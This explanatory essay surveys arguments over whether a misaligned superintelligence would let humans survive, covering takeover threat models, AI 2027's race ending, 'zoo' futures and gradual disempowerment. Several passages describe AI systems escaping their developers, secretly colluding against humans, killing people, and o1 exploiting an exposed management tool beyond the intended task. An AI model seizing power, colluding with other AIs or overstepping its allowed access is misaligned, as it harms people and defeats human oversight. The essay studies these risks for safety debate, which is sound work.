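Builders might also want the Earth for its material. Pulling apart a uniform sphere of mass M and radius R against its own gravity requires an energy of 3GM²/(5R), where G is the gravitational constant. The table compares the Earth with the sources of material that builders would probably use first.

| Source | Mass (kg) | Energy to take it apart (J) | Time in which the Sun gives out that much |
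|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid belt | 2.4 × 10²¹ | 10²⁶ | A quarter of a second |
| Moon | 7.3 × 10²² | 1.2 × 10²⁹ | Five minutes |
| Mercury | 3.3 × 10²³ | 1.8 × 10³⁰ | 80 minutes |
| Earth | 6.0 × 10²⁴ | 2.2 × 10³² | Almost seven days |

The Earth has 18 times as much material as Mercury, and each kilogram takes about seven times as much energy to remove. Heat limits how fast the material can be removed. At a surface temperature of 1,500 kelvin, removing the Earth would take 18 times as long as removing Mercury, or between 49,000 and 440,000 years, depending on how much of the energy turns into heat.

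Builders would also gain little by mining only the surface. The top kilometre of all the Earth's land weighs about 4 × 10²⁰ kilograms. The asteroid belt contains six times as much material, and it is far easier to launch. Removing that kilometre of land would destroy every forest, grassland and city. Living things make up less than a billionth of the Earth's mass, so they are worth almost nothing as raw material.

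The Earth would be a poor source of material for builders in space who needed only a light swarm, but there are two reasons it might still be mined. First, industry starts here, and the Earth's crust has the nearest ore until factories elsewhere can supply themselves. Second, the Earth contains about half the mass of the four rocky planets, which could matter much later to a builder with a use for unlimited amounts of rock. Mining on that scale would destroy every ecosystem, whether or not the builder wanted to harm them.

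### Protecting the Earth from the Sun

The Sun slowly brightens as it ages and will eventually make the Earth uninhabitable. By many estimates, complex life on the surface has about a billion years left. Harry examines whether a future civilisation could prevent this by star lifting, which means removing material from the Sun. A lighter star has less pressure in its core, so it burns its fuel more slowly.

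Harry simulated removing 5 × 10¹⁹ kilograms from the Sun each year, about a twentieth of the mass of Ceres. Over 5.1 billion years, this takes away 13% of the Sun's mass. The Earth's orbit widens by 15% as the Sun's gravity weakens, and at the end the Sun shines at 88% of its present brightness, instead of the more than 150% it would otherwise reach. In the simulation, the Earth stays in the habitable zone, where a planet can have liquid water on its surface, for another 9.2 billion years, compared with 1.7 billion without star lifting.

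A swarm of collectors close to the Sun would supply the energy by capturing about 1% of the Sun's output. Harry estimates that building it would take less than 1% of Mercury's mass. This would still use about 700 times as much of the Sun's power as leaving a gap for daylight, but the work wouldn't have to begin soon.

Harry describes using collectors or mirrors to concentrate sunlight on a small area of the Sun until particles fly off. But gas must reach millions of kelvin before its particles move fast enough to escape the Sun, so mirrors alone would fail here for the same reason as on Mercury. Harry also doubts that anyone could prevent collisions in a swarm for so long.

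An alternative is to block the ageing Sun completely and light the Earth with the laser array. Harry calculates that the giant planets contain enough fusion fuel to power the lasers for nine quadrillion years. Once the Sun has swollen into a red giant, the shade would have to be about 350,000 kilometres in radius, and if it failed, life on Earth would die within hours. Besides changes in light and temperature, Harry's list of threats includes the loss of the oceans, the end of continental drift and collisions with other bodies.

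If all this worked, wild animals could exist many times longer than they have so far. People who value species and ecosystems would consider that an enormous benefit. Others might not, because most wild animals die soon after birth, often painfully, and a longer future would contain far more of those deaths.

Star lifting could also destroy what Harry wants it to save. The Sun has about 333,000 times the mass of the Earth, and a builder who removed material much faster would be mining it. Taking the Sun apart completely would require as much energy as it puts out in tens of millions of years, but the Earth would lose its light and warmth long before the end. One commenter on *On eating the sun*, an online discussion of this idea, thinks people would probably not do it if they stayed in power, because most of them would want to go on living on Earth in their physical bodies.

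## Would a misaligned superintelligence let humans live?

If AI systems with aims nobody intended took over the world, human survival would depend on them. Some researchers expect that everyone would die. Others also regard a takeover as a disaster but think much of humanity would probably survive it. The probabilities in this debate apply only if a takeover happens.

### Three causes of death

In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt distinguishes three ways people could die. The first is that an AI might kill people to help it seize or keep power. An AI with an overwhelming advantage would have little need to, but a weaker one might see no other way to ensure that people weren't a threat. Failed takeover attempts by other AIs could also kill many people before one succeeded. But an AI that still needed human allies would have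 a reason to keep them alive for a while.

People could also die as a side effect of industrial expansion, from heat, darkness or the loss of the land that feeds them. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who used to work at OpenAI, thinks a climate ruined by rapid industrialisation is a more plausible and much more important danger than a Dyson sphere.

Finally, the AI might end up with odd preferences about what happens to humans, since people feature so heavily in training data. It might also want this particular planet for some purpose, such as a giant data centre (Christiano's example).

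A slight wish to keep people alive could prevent most deaths from industrial expansion, because sparing them would take very few of the AI's resources. It would do much less to prevent deaths from the other two causes. An AI in the middle of a struggle for control is unlikely to risk defeat for something it barely values.

### The case that everybody dies

Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares make the best-known case for extinction in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). In its story, a fictional AI called Sable escapes from the company that trained it, gains power in stages and eventually uses up the Earth. They offer this as one possible route and are much more confident about the ending. Their two central points, given in the book's online supplement (*Resources for Chapter 5*), are that humans are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem and that an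 AI is unlikely to care about them even a little. Soares said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that "we tend to die as a side effect" if an AI doesn't care about us and uses the world's resources for its own ends.

Soares had set out the reasoning earlier, in *But why would the AI kill us?* (Soares, 2023). He asks why an AI that is completely indifferent to humans wouldn't simply mine asteroids and leave the Earth alone, and answers that it can use both. The Sun has far more energy than the Earth's living things, but such an AI would still harvest those living things if they yielded more energy than it took to collect them. Soares recalls, without having checked, that burning a square metre of living matter releases about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight on the same area.

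That is roughly right for land. All living things store about 2 × 10²² joules, enough to supply the world's present energy use for about 30 years. The Sun emits that much in about 50 millionths of a second, so living things would be useful fuel only early in the expansion, before the AI had much industry in space.

Soares's other reason why a misaligned superintelligence might kill humans is that people who have built one superintelligence could build another. He thinks it would probably be easier for the AI to kill them than to watch them forever or protect everything it owns from a future rival.

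Yudkowsky's essay on sunlight argues against the hope, common among people who want faster AI development, that the solar system is too big for machines to bother with the Earth. He compares the tiny share of sunlight that a swarm's builder would lose by leaving a hole for the Earth to $77 out of the $170 billion that the French businessman Bernard Arnault owned. Arnault, he points out, will not send you $77 just because he can easily afford it. A plain hole wide enough for normal daylight would be equivalent to about $2.4 million, but the argument still holds, because the builder would accept even a small loss only if it wanted the Earth to have sunlight.

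In the online discussion of *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, readers objected to the choice of Arnault as the example. One pointed out that he has given sums in the tens of millions to charity, so anybody who predicted that he would spare a little for the less fortunate would have been correct. Another observed that humanity would be asking to keep what it already has, which people grant much more readily than a gift. There is also only one Earth to spare, while Arnault couldn't afford to give $77 to everybody who might ask.

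The reply was that givers choose their causes and might not choose humans. A late generation of AI might have thousands of earlier generations with at least as good a claim to its generosity. The objections to Yudkowsky show that agents with vast resources sometimes do small favours for others, but they don't undermine his narrower claim that the size of the solar system can't protect people from a machine with no interest in them at all.

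### Could people pay their way?

An indifferent AI might still keep humans if they were useful. The economic law of comparative advantage sounds reassuring because it holds that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. Yudkowsky works through an example with two countries that each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns.

| | Hours for 10 hot dogs | Hours for 15 buns | Hours of work without trade | Hours of work with trade |
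|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedonia | 6 | 4 | 26 | 25 |
| Sylvania | 10 | 10 | 50 | 45 |

With trade, Freedonia makes 60 buns and 15 hot dogs, Sylvania makes 45 hot dogs, and Freedonia swaps 30 of its buns for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs. Freedonia saves one hour and Sylvania saves five hours, even though Freedonia is faster at both jobs.

But the calculation assumes that the people of Sylvania exist and keep their land. It compares trading with Sylvania to ignoring it, but not to taking the land and putting something more productive on it. European settlers in the Americas often did this. Yudkowsky observes that comparative advantage didn't save horses once there were cars. The United States had more than 20 million horses in 1915 and about 3 million by 1960.

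People would pass the same test only if they produced more than whatever else could use their resources. A human body runs on about 100 watts. Crops turn at most about 1% of sunlight into food, so feeding one person takes at least 10,000 watts of sunlight. Solar panels with 20% efficiency on the same land would supply 2,000 watts of electricity, enough for nearly three of Nvidia's H100 chips. To earn a living by trade alone, a person would have to be worth more to the AI than those chips or whatever better hardware it had by then.

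The book's supplement denies that people would be useful to a misaligned superintelligence. *Will AI find us useful to keep around?* says that teams of humans and chess programs now play worse than the program alone, and that doctors who consult an AI often diagnose less accurately than the AI does by itself. *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution* argues that even an AI that wanted to learn the kinds of truth people like to express wouldn't get the most of them by keeping today's humans, because it could create something that needed fewer resources and produced more.

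*What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* argues, on the other side, that a much stronger species can profit from keeping a weaker one alive. Wolves leave the young of one kind of baboon alone, probably because the baboons help them find rodents, and humans protect bees, which they could exterminate, because bees pollinate crops. But this reason protects bees only while nobody has a cheaper way to pollinate. Soares makes the same point about cows, which people keep partly because they can't yet make beef more cheaply without them. Usefulness could protect people in the early years, while factories still needed human workers. After that, the AI would need some other reason to want them alive.

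### What it would cost to spare people

In reply to Soares's post, Christiano wrote that a takeover might well kill billions of people, but that the chance was more like 50% than 99%. He guessed that an AI would gain between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources by letting everybody die. He thought sparing people would mainly delay the AI, by more like a month than a year, because it would have to expand more slowly to keep the Earth habitable.

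A rough calculation supports the size of these figures. The cosmic endowment extends to places that are now within about 16.5 billion light years, the farthest that a probe leaving today at almost the speed of light could ever reach. Each year of delay shortens that distance by about one light year. Volume grows with the cube of distance, so the share of the reachable universe lost per year is

3 × 1 ÷ 16.5 billion ≈ 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰

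If an AI is patient and values distant galaxies as much as nearby ones, a month's delay would lose it about one part in 66 billion of what it could otherwise gain.

Greenblatt ranks the options by the resources they would take. Protecting the whole Earth from catastrophic damage would take the most, though probably still less than a billionth of all resources. Keeping people alive in shelters while industry boiled the oceans would take less. Storing or running them as uploads might need only a trillionth. So people could survive even if forests and wild animals didn't.

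Christiano points out that a trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year. People spend far more than that on preserving nature, avoiding harm to strangers they hardly care about and honouring gods that most of them don't believe in. He thinks there are many ways a machine could come to care slightly about the civilisation that made it, and that nobody has described a realistic AI psychology that would reliably rule them all out.

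A calculation by Carl Shulman, another researcher in the discussion, also weakens Soares's argument about future rivals. He found that several superintelligent guards for every human would use little energy compared with the humans themselves. An AI that is firmly in charge could therefore let people live and still prevent them from building anything dangerous, though it may not have the guards before then.

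### When a month is expensive

Christiano thinks conflict between powerful AIs is the most likely reason humanity would die after a takeover. Suppose two equally strong AIs each double their industry every month and will eventually divide the reachable universe in proportion to their strength. If one pauses for a month to move people into shelters, the other becomes twice as strong, and the one that paused gets a third of the universe instead of half. That loss of a sixth of the universe is about ten billion times the loss from the delay if both paused together.

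The obvious solution is an agreement to pause, so Greenblatt counts this danger only when AIs can't coordinate. But several AIs might make an efficient bargain among themselves and leave humans out of it.

An impatient AI is also dangerous. If a month's delay would lose it more than a millionth of everything it values, a tiny motive to spare humans won't make it wait. But Greenblatt notes that such an AI would be less interested in a slow takeover and more willing to accept a deal from humans.

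The AI might also have a motive to spare humanity but never act on it. Greenblatt observes that people and organisations almost never manage to carry out extremely small priorities that are unrelated to their main work, even ones that require few resources. He considers it unlikely, but not absurd, that humanity would die because the AI never got around to saving it.

### Payment from elsewhere

Even an AI with no concern for people might spare them if someone else gave it something in return. In the simplest version, the AI trades with aliens. If it expected to meet other civilisations in the distant future, it might keep humans, or detailed records of their brains, in case one of those civilisations wanted them. One participant in the discussion of Yudkowsky's essay compared this to keeping an inherited artwork that costs a dollar a year to store because someone might one day buy it.

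Other versions don't require the parties to meet. In acausal trade, each side predicts what the other would do and acts accordingly, without communicating. In a related idea, evidential cooperation in large worlds, an agent that believes the universe contains many others who reason as it does can treat its own decision as evidence about theirs. If it spares the weak creatures in its power, others like it probably do the same, perhaps including some who hold power over things it values.

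Christiano also describes how humans elsewhere might make an offer. People who had kept control of their own AI could run simulations of AIs that wrongly believed they had won, and reward those that treated humans kindly. An AI that really had won couldn't be sure that it wasn't in one of these tests. Suppose it thought there was a one-in-a-million chance that it was, and that the prize was a thousandth of a universe. The expected reward would be

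10⁻⁶ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁹

of a universe, about 66 times the cost of a month's delay.

The weakest assumption is that simulators would reward an AI for sparing humans. Just as many simulators might reward something else, such as copying humans or replacing them with a happier species. The AI would also have to care about resources in a world it can't observe. Soares says evidential cooperation has looked like "mumbojumbo" to him whenever he has examined it closely. He also asks why distant benefactors would trade for the survival of humans in particular when they could spend their wealth helping so many others.

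One reader of Greenblatt's notes accepted the logic but gave no more than a 10–15% chance that an AI would have even a slight reason to spare people. The reader assigned about 1% to preferences left over from training, 1% to trade with surviving humans in other branches of reality, and 5–10% to dealings with aliens. Greenblatt's own estimate is 85%, and he has attributed somewhat more than half of it to trade. No experiment bears on these estimates, because nobody knows whether these trading partners exist.

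Some people add that sparing humans would take few resources and would show an AI's future partners that it doesn't betray those who helped it. This may not be a strong signal, because defeated humans can't retaliate or return a favour. If an AI killed them, another AI might not take that as evidence of how it treats its equals.

### Greenblatt's estimate

Greenblatt calls his notes low-effort and the subject very speculative. If AI takes over, he expects about half of all living people to die and puts the chance of human extinction at about 25%. The table shows how he reaches these estimates.

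| Cause of death | Chance that a large share of people die | Chance of extinction | Average share of people who die |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% | 15% | 30% |
| The AI wants to kill or alter people | 8% | 4% | No figure |
| The takeover itself, if industry doesn't cause extinction | No figure | 5% | 25% |
| All causes | No figure | 25% | 50% |

The first row starts from the 85% chance that an AI has at least a slight motive to keep people alive. There is a 20% chance that such a motive isn't enough, because of impatience, competition or neglect, which leaves

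0.85 × 0.8 ≈ 70%

He then allows for perhaps a 30% chance that the AI has a much stronger motive, worth more than a thousandth of its resources, which would usually overcome these obstacles. He also allows that the AI might not want to expand rapidly. Together, these adjustments lower his estimate of the chance that industry kills a large share of people to about 25%.

If the three extinction risks were independent, they would combine to about 22%, which Greenblatt rounds up to 25%. In the other 75% of cases, he expects about 35% of people to die. That adds roughly a quarter of humanity to the expected deaths, for a total of 50%.

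He defines "takeover" as misaligned AIs seizing effectively all power, which excludes cases where they acquire it through deals with humans that they largely honour. "Death" includes changing people into someone very different without their informed consent, for instance by rewiring their brains so that they approve of the AI, and uploading people who would object even after reflection. Extinction counts only if it results from the takeover and happens within 300 years of it.

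These figures assume that a takeover happens, so somebody who thinks a takeover has a 20% chance of happening would get a 5% chance of extinction by this route. The estimates also shift easily. In the discussion of Soares's post, Greenblatt had first put the chance that an AI would kill more than 99% of people at 50%, then at about a third, and later at perhaps 20%.

An average of 50% could also mean either that half of humanity dies in every case or that there is an even chance of everyone dying or no one dying. John Clark Levin, in a later criticism of the notes, expects something closer to the second, with either relatively few deaths or extinction. He argues that people would fight back, so they are unlikely to die passively as industry spreads around them unless they have lost all power almost at once. If he is right, Greenblatt gives too much probability to intermediate death tolls,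 and whether people survive depends much more on the struggle for control than on the AI's later generosity.

### A fixed share or the best use?

Both sides talk about an AI that cares "a little", but the phrase has two meanings that lead to opposite results. Sparing humanity would delay an AI by a month. If the AI could otherwise reach ten billion galaxies of a hundred billion stars each, it would lose one part in 66 billion of them, which is 0.15 of a galaxy, or 15 billion stars.

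One kind of AI divides its resources among its aims in fixed proportions and sets aside a billionth for human survival. That share is ten galaxies, far more than human survival requires, so humanity lives. If the AI could reach only a thousandth as many galaxies, the share and the amount required would both shrink by the same factor, and humanity would still live.

The other kind adds everything up and picks the highest total. If R is the number of stars it can use, f the fraction lost by sparing humanity and v the value of human survival measured in stars, it lets people live only if

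v > fR

Here fR is 15 billion. The AI might value humanity as highly as a billion stars and still let everybody die, because the delay would lose it fifteen times as much. If it could never leave the solar system, R would be 1. A month's delay would then lose it about one part in 60 billion of the Sun's remaining five billion years, so the AI would save people if it valued them at more than that fraction of one star. Human survival is therefore less likely when an AI of this kind can reach more stars.

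One critic of Greenblatt's notes said he wrongly assumed that an AI that cares slightly about humans would give them a small share of its resources. The critic argued that somebody who likes peaches much more than apples buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of the fruit budget on apples. Greenblatt answered that by slight caring he meant a willingness to give up the resources actually required when the decision comes. He thinks people have this kind of motive, since even fairly committed utilitarians probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain an extra galaxy. His 85% estimate therefore assumes that most AIs would have either a motive of this kind or someone who would compensate them for sparing humans. If AIs instead choose whatever gives the greatest total value, the estimate should be much lower.

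### Which kind would training produce?

Today's language models learn first from human writing, which is full of promises, prohibitions and divided loyalties. A system that picked up this mixture might never combine its concerns into a single measure. It might also learn a rule against trampling on others. One commenter on Soares's post suggests that AIs could come to respect the boundaries of any being that matters morally. Such an AI wouldn't want to create humans if none existed, but it would leave existing ones alone. This would protect people already alive better than a general liking for humans would, because an AI that only liked humans in general could replace them with others.

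Training that rewards a system only for results favours persistent systems. Yudkowsky cites a 2024 security test of OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model. The model was supposed to break into a program to obtain hidden text, but the program had failed to start. o1 scanned the network, found a management tool that the testers had exposed by mistake, and used it to start a new copy of the program with a command to print the text. Yudkowsky argues that training on harder and harder problems produces this persistence, and that companies will keep training for it because persistent systems earn more money.

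The episode is good evidence that such training produces systems that look for unplanned ways to succeed, but much weaker evidence about how they treat bystanders, because nobody stood to lose anything in the test. A persistent machine could still follow rules about whom it may harm, as many persistent people do.

An AI's aims are harder to predict once it redesigns itself or builds its successors. If it wants its many aims to be consistent, it might combine them into one measure and drop whatever scores badly. Or it might protect its scruples along with its other aims. Soares expects the first outcome to be much more common. He thinks getting an AI to care even a tiny amount about humans, in a way that survives as it grows more capable, is almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem. Christiano considers such predictions about machine psychology wildly overconfident.

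### Care that goes wrong

An AI that cares a little might also care about the wrong thing. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, another page of the book's supplement, argues that an AI that behaves well 95% of the time isn't necessarily 95% kind, because it could have many different reasons to behave well. Soares compares a slightly caring AI to people who want to preserve nature but also want to end the suffering of wild animals. Given enough power, they might change nature so much that little of it was left. An AI that treated humanity the same way could end up with an improved imitation of people, and Soares counts that as killing them.

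Some possibilities are worse. A reader of Greenblatt's notes imagines crude simulated humans who praise the AI around the clock. Commenters on Yudkowsky's essay mention people locked in a pleasure dome, and one complains that those who are optimistic about an AI caring slightly for humans rarely mention fates worse than death alongside that hope. This worry is more serious because sparing people would take few resources, so an AI could act on a faint wish to rearrange them as easily as on a faint wish to leave them alone.

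Greenblatt accepts that such motives are possible but gives them only an 8% chance, as the table shows. He expects that an AI that reflected on its aims would usually settle on something less specific than the condition of the humans now alive. The same argument could count against benevolent motives, since a wish to protect these particular humans is just as specific. The argument is weaker against a general rule not to harm whoever already exists, which may be the most plausible form of slight care.

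### What Soares concedes

When Christiano pressed him, Soares took a less absolute position than the title of his later book. He said he wasn't confidently ruling out a small future for humanity on an asteroid turned into a computer, in an alien zoo or even around a star of its own. He also found it plausible that an AI would save people's brain states and sell them to aliens. He hadn't thought much about which outcome was most likely, because they mattered little to him compared with losing the rest of the universe.

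Shulman objected that most people care far more about whether they and their families will die than about distant galaxies. He said that if death isn't nearly certain, announcing that it is would be as wrong as climate activists claiming that one missed target will kill everybody. Soares answered that his post concerned only a completely indifferent AI, and that a warning about lethal danger doesn't have to list every exotic afterlife. The first answer is a fair defense of the post. But a book that predicts in its title that everyone will die also has to claim that the AI won't care about humans at all, which Christiano disputes.

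When Greenblatt published his notes in 2025, Soares stressed their agreement that a rogue superintelligence would permanently ruin the future and at best leave humans as something like zoo animals. He repeated that an AI's weak preferences about people would probably become distorted. He also doubted that an AI was likely to copy people and sell the copies to aliens, and thought most versions of this would involve a step that ordinary people call death. The buyers might run several copies of the same person, wait billions of years before starting any of them, or alter the copies' minds first.

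Greenblatt's hopes depend less on copies than this reply implies. He reckons that scanning everyone would delay the AI about as long as moving them into shelters, so an AI that wanted people to survive at all would save little time by keeping only their scans instead of keeping their bodies alive.

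## What would it mean to be kept as in a zoo?

A zoo-like future is one in which humans, or creatures made from them, live on at the discretion of a power they cannot influence. That description fits a cage with a few specimens in it. It also fits Bernal's human zoo of 1929, whose inhabitants would not notice that anyone was managing them. To compare such futures, it helps to split the word "zoo" into features that can vary separately:

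- The keeper might protect all eight billion people, or a few thousand, or nobody now alive if it planned to recreate humans later.
- People might be free to move around and have children, or the keeper might control both.
- The keeper might leave bodies and minds alone or reshape them to suit itself.
- People might know their position, suspect it or have no idea.
- The keeper might be able to withdraw its protection at any time, or something might bind it to continue. By definition, the people themselves can't end the arrangement.

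Comfort is separate from control. Globaia's *How It Could Go* charts 26 imagined futures by human control and wellbeing. Most involve giving up control, though that reflects what writers have thought of, not what is likely.

### Kind keepers and useful servants

Three of Tegmark's twelve scenarios have an AI as keeper. Foro CILAC's *The 12 scenarios in which we could live* compares the few humans kept by the zookeeper to endangered pandas, displayed for the AIs' entertainment. The benevolent dictator rules openly. In Tegmark's book, it lets people move between regions with different rules, but it limits births and bans weapons and rival superintelligences. The protector god, in Conn's summary, hides so well that many people doubt it exists. People are generally unhappy only under the zookeeper, but they couldn't remove the AI in any of the three scenarios.

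Hinton has proposed that we aim for something close to a kind keeper. At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, he said that developers should stop trying to dominate AI and give it "maternal instincts" instead (Rogelberg, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*, Fortune). He reasoned that a mother and her baby are the only example we have of a more intelligent being controlled by a less intelligent one. In another version of the remark, recorded in Contemporary Quotations' *Hinton and AI*, he called becoming the AI's babies "the only good outcome".

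Evolution gave mothers this instinct because babies without a caring parent tended to die. Nothing similar would act on an AI, so its makers would have to supply the instinct. Hinton said he didn't know how to do that technically, according to Entrepreneur. A baby's control is also narrow, since crying gets it fed but gives it no say in where the family lives. Babies grow up and look after themselves, whereas people might never catch up with a superintelligence.

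The biophysicist Gregory Stock, in *'We're the best servants anyone could dream of!'*, an extract from his 2026 book, doubts that an AI would bother to confine anybody. He argues that AI does best in a cold vacuum and has little use for a wet planet, and that people already work late into the night to build its chips, power stations and data centres. A middling AI that wanted servants would let people go on believing that it served them. They would keep their numbers, bodies and freedom of movement, and would lack only the knowledge that they were serving the AI.

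Stock doesn't expect AI to exterminate humanity, but he describes how it could. It would wait a century while people handed over transport, food, power and communications, and then switch itself off. The AI would not need to confine people, because they could no longer survive without it. As with trade, people's usefulness protects them only until machines can do the same work more cheaply.

### The race ending of AI 2027

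*AI 2027* (2025) is a detailed scenario with two endings. In the "race" ending, a comfortable life under AI rule lasts less than a year. An American company, OpenBrain, has built an AI called Agent-4, which has a jumble of goals, roughly to do impressive research, gain knowledge and resources, and increase the power of its own collective. Its successor, Agent-5, serves those goals. China is three months behind and offers large concessions in exchange for a pause, but OpenBrain persuades the president not to stop while America is winning. Agent-5 gains influence through lobbying and excellent advice. December 2027 is probably the last month in which humans could plausibly keep control.

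During 2028 Agent-5 takes over much of the economy, and by the end of the year special zones are making a million robots a month. China's AI has somewhat different goals, but it and Agent-5 secretly agree to support each other against humans. In 2029 the governments make peace and replace both systems with a jointly designed one, Consensus-1. Its goals are a compromise between those of the two AIs, though the governments believe its aim is for both countries to flourish.

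People realise by late 2029 that they are obsolete. They collect a luxurious basic income and enjoy extraordinary entertainment, and most diseases can be cured. Everyone knows that the AIs could overpower humanity, but people trust them more with each week that passes quietly. This future is already like a zoo, and it is pleasant for most people.

By early 2030 the factories can expand only into the places where people live. Consensus-1 builds around these places for about three months, then kills nearly everybody with biological weapons and hunts down the survivors with drones. Robots scan the victims' brains and store the copies "for future study or revival". By 2035 satellites made from trillions of tons of planetary material orbit the Sun. Bioengineered creatures that are "to humans what corgis are to wolves" live among the laboratories on Earth. They sit in office-like rooms all day,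 watching readouts and excitedly approving of everything, because their approval satisfies some of Agent-4's drives.

*AI 2027* remarks in a note that, because of the scans, only a few people "arguably" died. It says in another that if the Earth were special to Agent-4, material could come from Mercury and the asteroids instead. The quantities support this. Ten trillion tonnes is about 1/6,400 of the mass of the lightest bubble of floating collectors at Mercury's distance, and the asteroid belt contains more than 200,000 times those ten trillion tonnes. People die in this scenario because they are in the way for a few months, long before anyone needs the Earth's material.

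Agent-4's psychology is less convincing, because if training could leave it with a taste for approval, it could also have left it with a reluctance to kill. But the story shows why being comfortable is poor evidence of being safe. Consensus-1 treats people well in 2029 because it is still consolidating its power, and they could not have known this from their daily lives.

### Good lives on a sliver of the universe

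*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, an online essay, expects AIs to take almost everything and leave humanity a small share, which would be the only limit on how well people live. It rejects the comparison with factory farming because farm animals suffer as a side effect of extracting something useful from them. A technologically mature superintelligence would need nothing from people, so it would have no such reason to treat them badly. The essay assumes that the AIs would care slightly about people, much as people probably wouldn't want an existing civilisation of intelligent octopuses to die out or suffer if helping them were safe and took few resources.

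The essay puts the reachable universe at about four billion galaxies. If each has a hundred billion stars, a trillionth of the total is

4 × 10⁹ × 10¹¹ × 10⁻¹² = 4 × 10⁸ stars

or one star for every twenty people now alive. That is hardly poverty, but the share would never grow. No human mind could expand to match the strongest AIs, and in the very distant future, as matter and energy run out, people would have to live shorter lives or reduce their numbers.

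A fixed share also limits births. At ten billion people per star, 400 million stars hold 4 × 10¹⁸ people. A population growing by 1% a year would reach that number in about 2,000 years if it could travel fast enough. The whole reachable universe has a trillion times more resources, but the same growth would fill it in about 4,800 years. Any lasting civilisation must eventually limit its numbers, and captivity mainly determines who sets the limit.

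The essay is about "the future of humanity", which need not include anyone now alive. In the discussion below it, the author concedes that a very stingy superintelligence could let everybody die and restart humanity later from genetic data, with AIs acting as the first human society. People alive today might reasonably not consider that survival.

The table compares the published cases. Several of them leave a feature open.

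| Case | Who remains | Movement and children | Alteration | Do they know? | What could end the protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zookeeper | Some humans | Captive; children not specified | Not specified | Yes | The AI's decision |
| Protector god | Everybody | Free as far as they can tell | None mentioned | Many don't | The AI's decision |
| Benevolent dictator | Everybody | Free to move; limited births | None mentioned | Yes | The AI's decision |
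| Hinton's AI mother | Everybody | Not specified | None mentioned | Yes | Loss of the instinct |
| Stock's servants | Everybody | Free | None mentioned | No | The AI switching itself off |
| *AI 2027*, race ending | Human-like creatures | Not specified | Extreme | Not specified | A change in what satisfies the AI |
| Permanent disempowerment | Humanity or its descendants | Free within their share | Not specified | Presumably | A change in the AIs' values |

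### How people could lose control without a takeover

In all these cases an AI holds power because it seized power, was given it or was built to have it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how people could end up in a similar position even if no AI ever tried to take over. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well because they need people to function. Voting and consumer choice help, but the need for human work matters more, and we hardly notice it because it has always been there.

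In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of the economy, and for over a century about 60% of national income has gone to labour. Shops stock coffee because people have money to buy it, and most of them have money because somebody needs their work. If AI does the work for less, the money goes elsewhere. Firms that insist on human oversight lose business to firms that don't, and nobody invests in skills that machines will soon replace.

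People might keep getting richer while their share of the economy shrinks. Suppose they start with 70% of all spending and their spending grows by 3% a year, while the economy doubles every year. After ten years they are a third richer, but their share of spending has fallen to about 0.09%. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. The disempowerment becomes absolute if AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until even food is unaffordable. As the earlier comparison with chips suggested, the land that feeds one person could be worth more as a site for solar panels.

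States have depended on people for taxes, soldiers and officials. Governments that live on oil revenue depend on their citizens less, so they can ignore most of them as long as they keep the elites and the army loyal. Even a dictator, though, needs police, who might refuse an order. Automated police would obey, and AI surveillance could let the state stop a protest before it started.

Culture has had a similar safeguard. Ideas needed people to hold and spread them, so an ideology that destroyed its followers usually disappeared with them. This safeguard weakens once AIs also produce, spread and consume culture. Kulveit and colleagues see a harmless early example in "Sydney", an emotionally volatile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. News stories and posts about Sydney became training data, and a few lines of prompting can now make other companies' models behave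 the same way.

Trying to repair one of these systems may put more strain on another. If the state pays an income to everyone who has lost their job, people become dependent on the state just as it stops depending on them. Kulveit and colleagues compare people in this position to cattle on an industrial farm, "fed and housed by systems they neither comprehend nor influence". Such a future might have no single keeper. That would make it more precarious than most of Tegmark's scenarios, because people would have nobody's goodwill to rely on, only economic and political incentives that no longer favoured them.

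Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this account leaves out human resistance. In the account, every feedback loop makes matters worse, and society slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition. But people react to what they believe is coming as well as to what has happened. A rumour can ruin a sound bank if enough customers believe it, and the expectation of superintelligence could likewise set off political upheaval before the technology arrives. Jedlička calls such an upheaval a "social singularity".

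This is a good reason to doubt that the decline would be smooth, but a weaker reason to expect people to win, because strikes, boycotts and mutinies work only while somebody needs the workers, customers and soldiers. Resistance would therefore have to succeed early. Kulveit and colleagues fear that people might notice the danger and still fail to coordinate, partly because companies that profit from automation would use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion. They also admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing the outcome.

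### Would a comfortable kept life be a catastrophe?

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom defines an existential risk as one that threatens the premature extinction of intelligent life from Earth, or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable development. An existential catastrophe occurs if such a threat comes true. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

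Under both definitions, if humanity could have settled four billion galaxies and ends up with a trillionth of them forever, it has lost nearly all its potential, however pleasant life is for those who remain. But the AIs' lives might count too. Bostrom's definition covers all intelligent life that comes from Earth, and Ord includes in "humanity" any new kinds of moral agent that people create. Much of that potential might therefore survive if the AIs had rich and worthwhile lives of their own, but not if they filled the galaxies with paperclips. Whether a catastrophe had happened could then depend on what the AIs did elsewhere, even if the lives of the humans they kept were the same in either case.

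Philip Pettit's account of freedom explains what might be wrong with the kept life itself. *Republicanism* (1997) argues that people are free when they have no master, meaning nobody who can interfere in their choices at will. A slave whose kind master never interferes is still unfree, because everything he does depends on the master's continued goodwill, so he has reason to flatter the master and watch his moods. By this standard, every case in the table with a powerful AI in charge involves domination, including the protector god's, whose subjects don't know they have a master. Laws can restrict people without dominating them if they can challenge and control the lawmakers.

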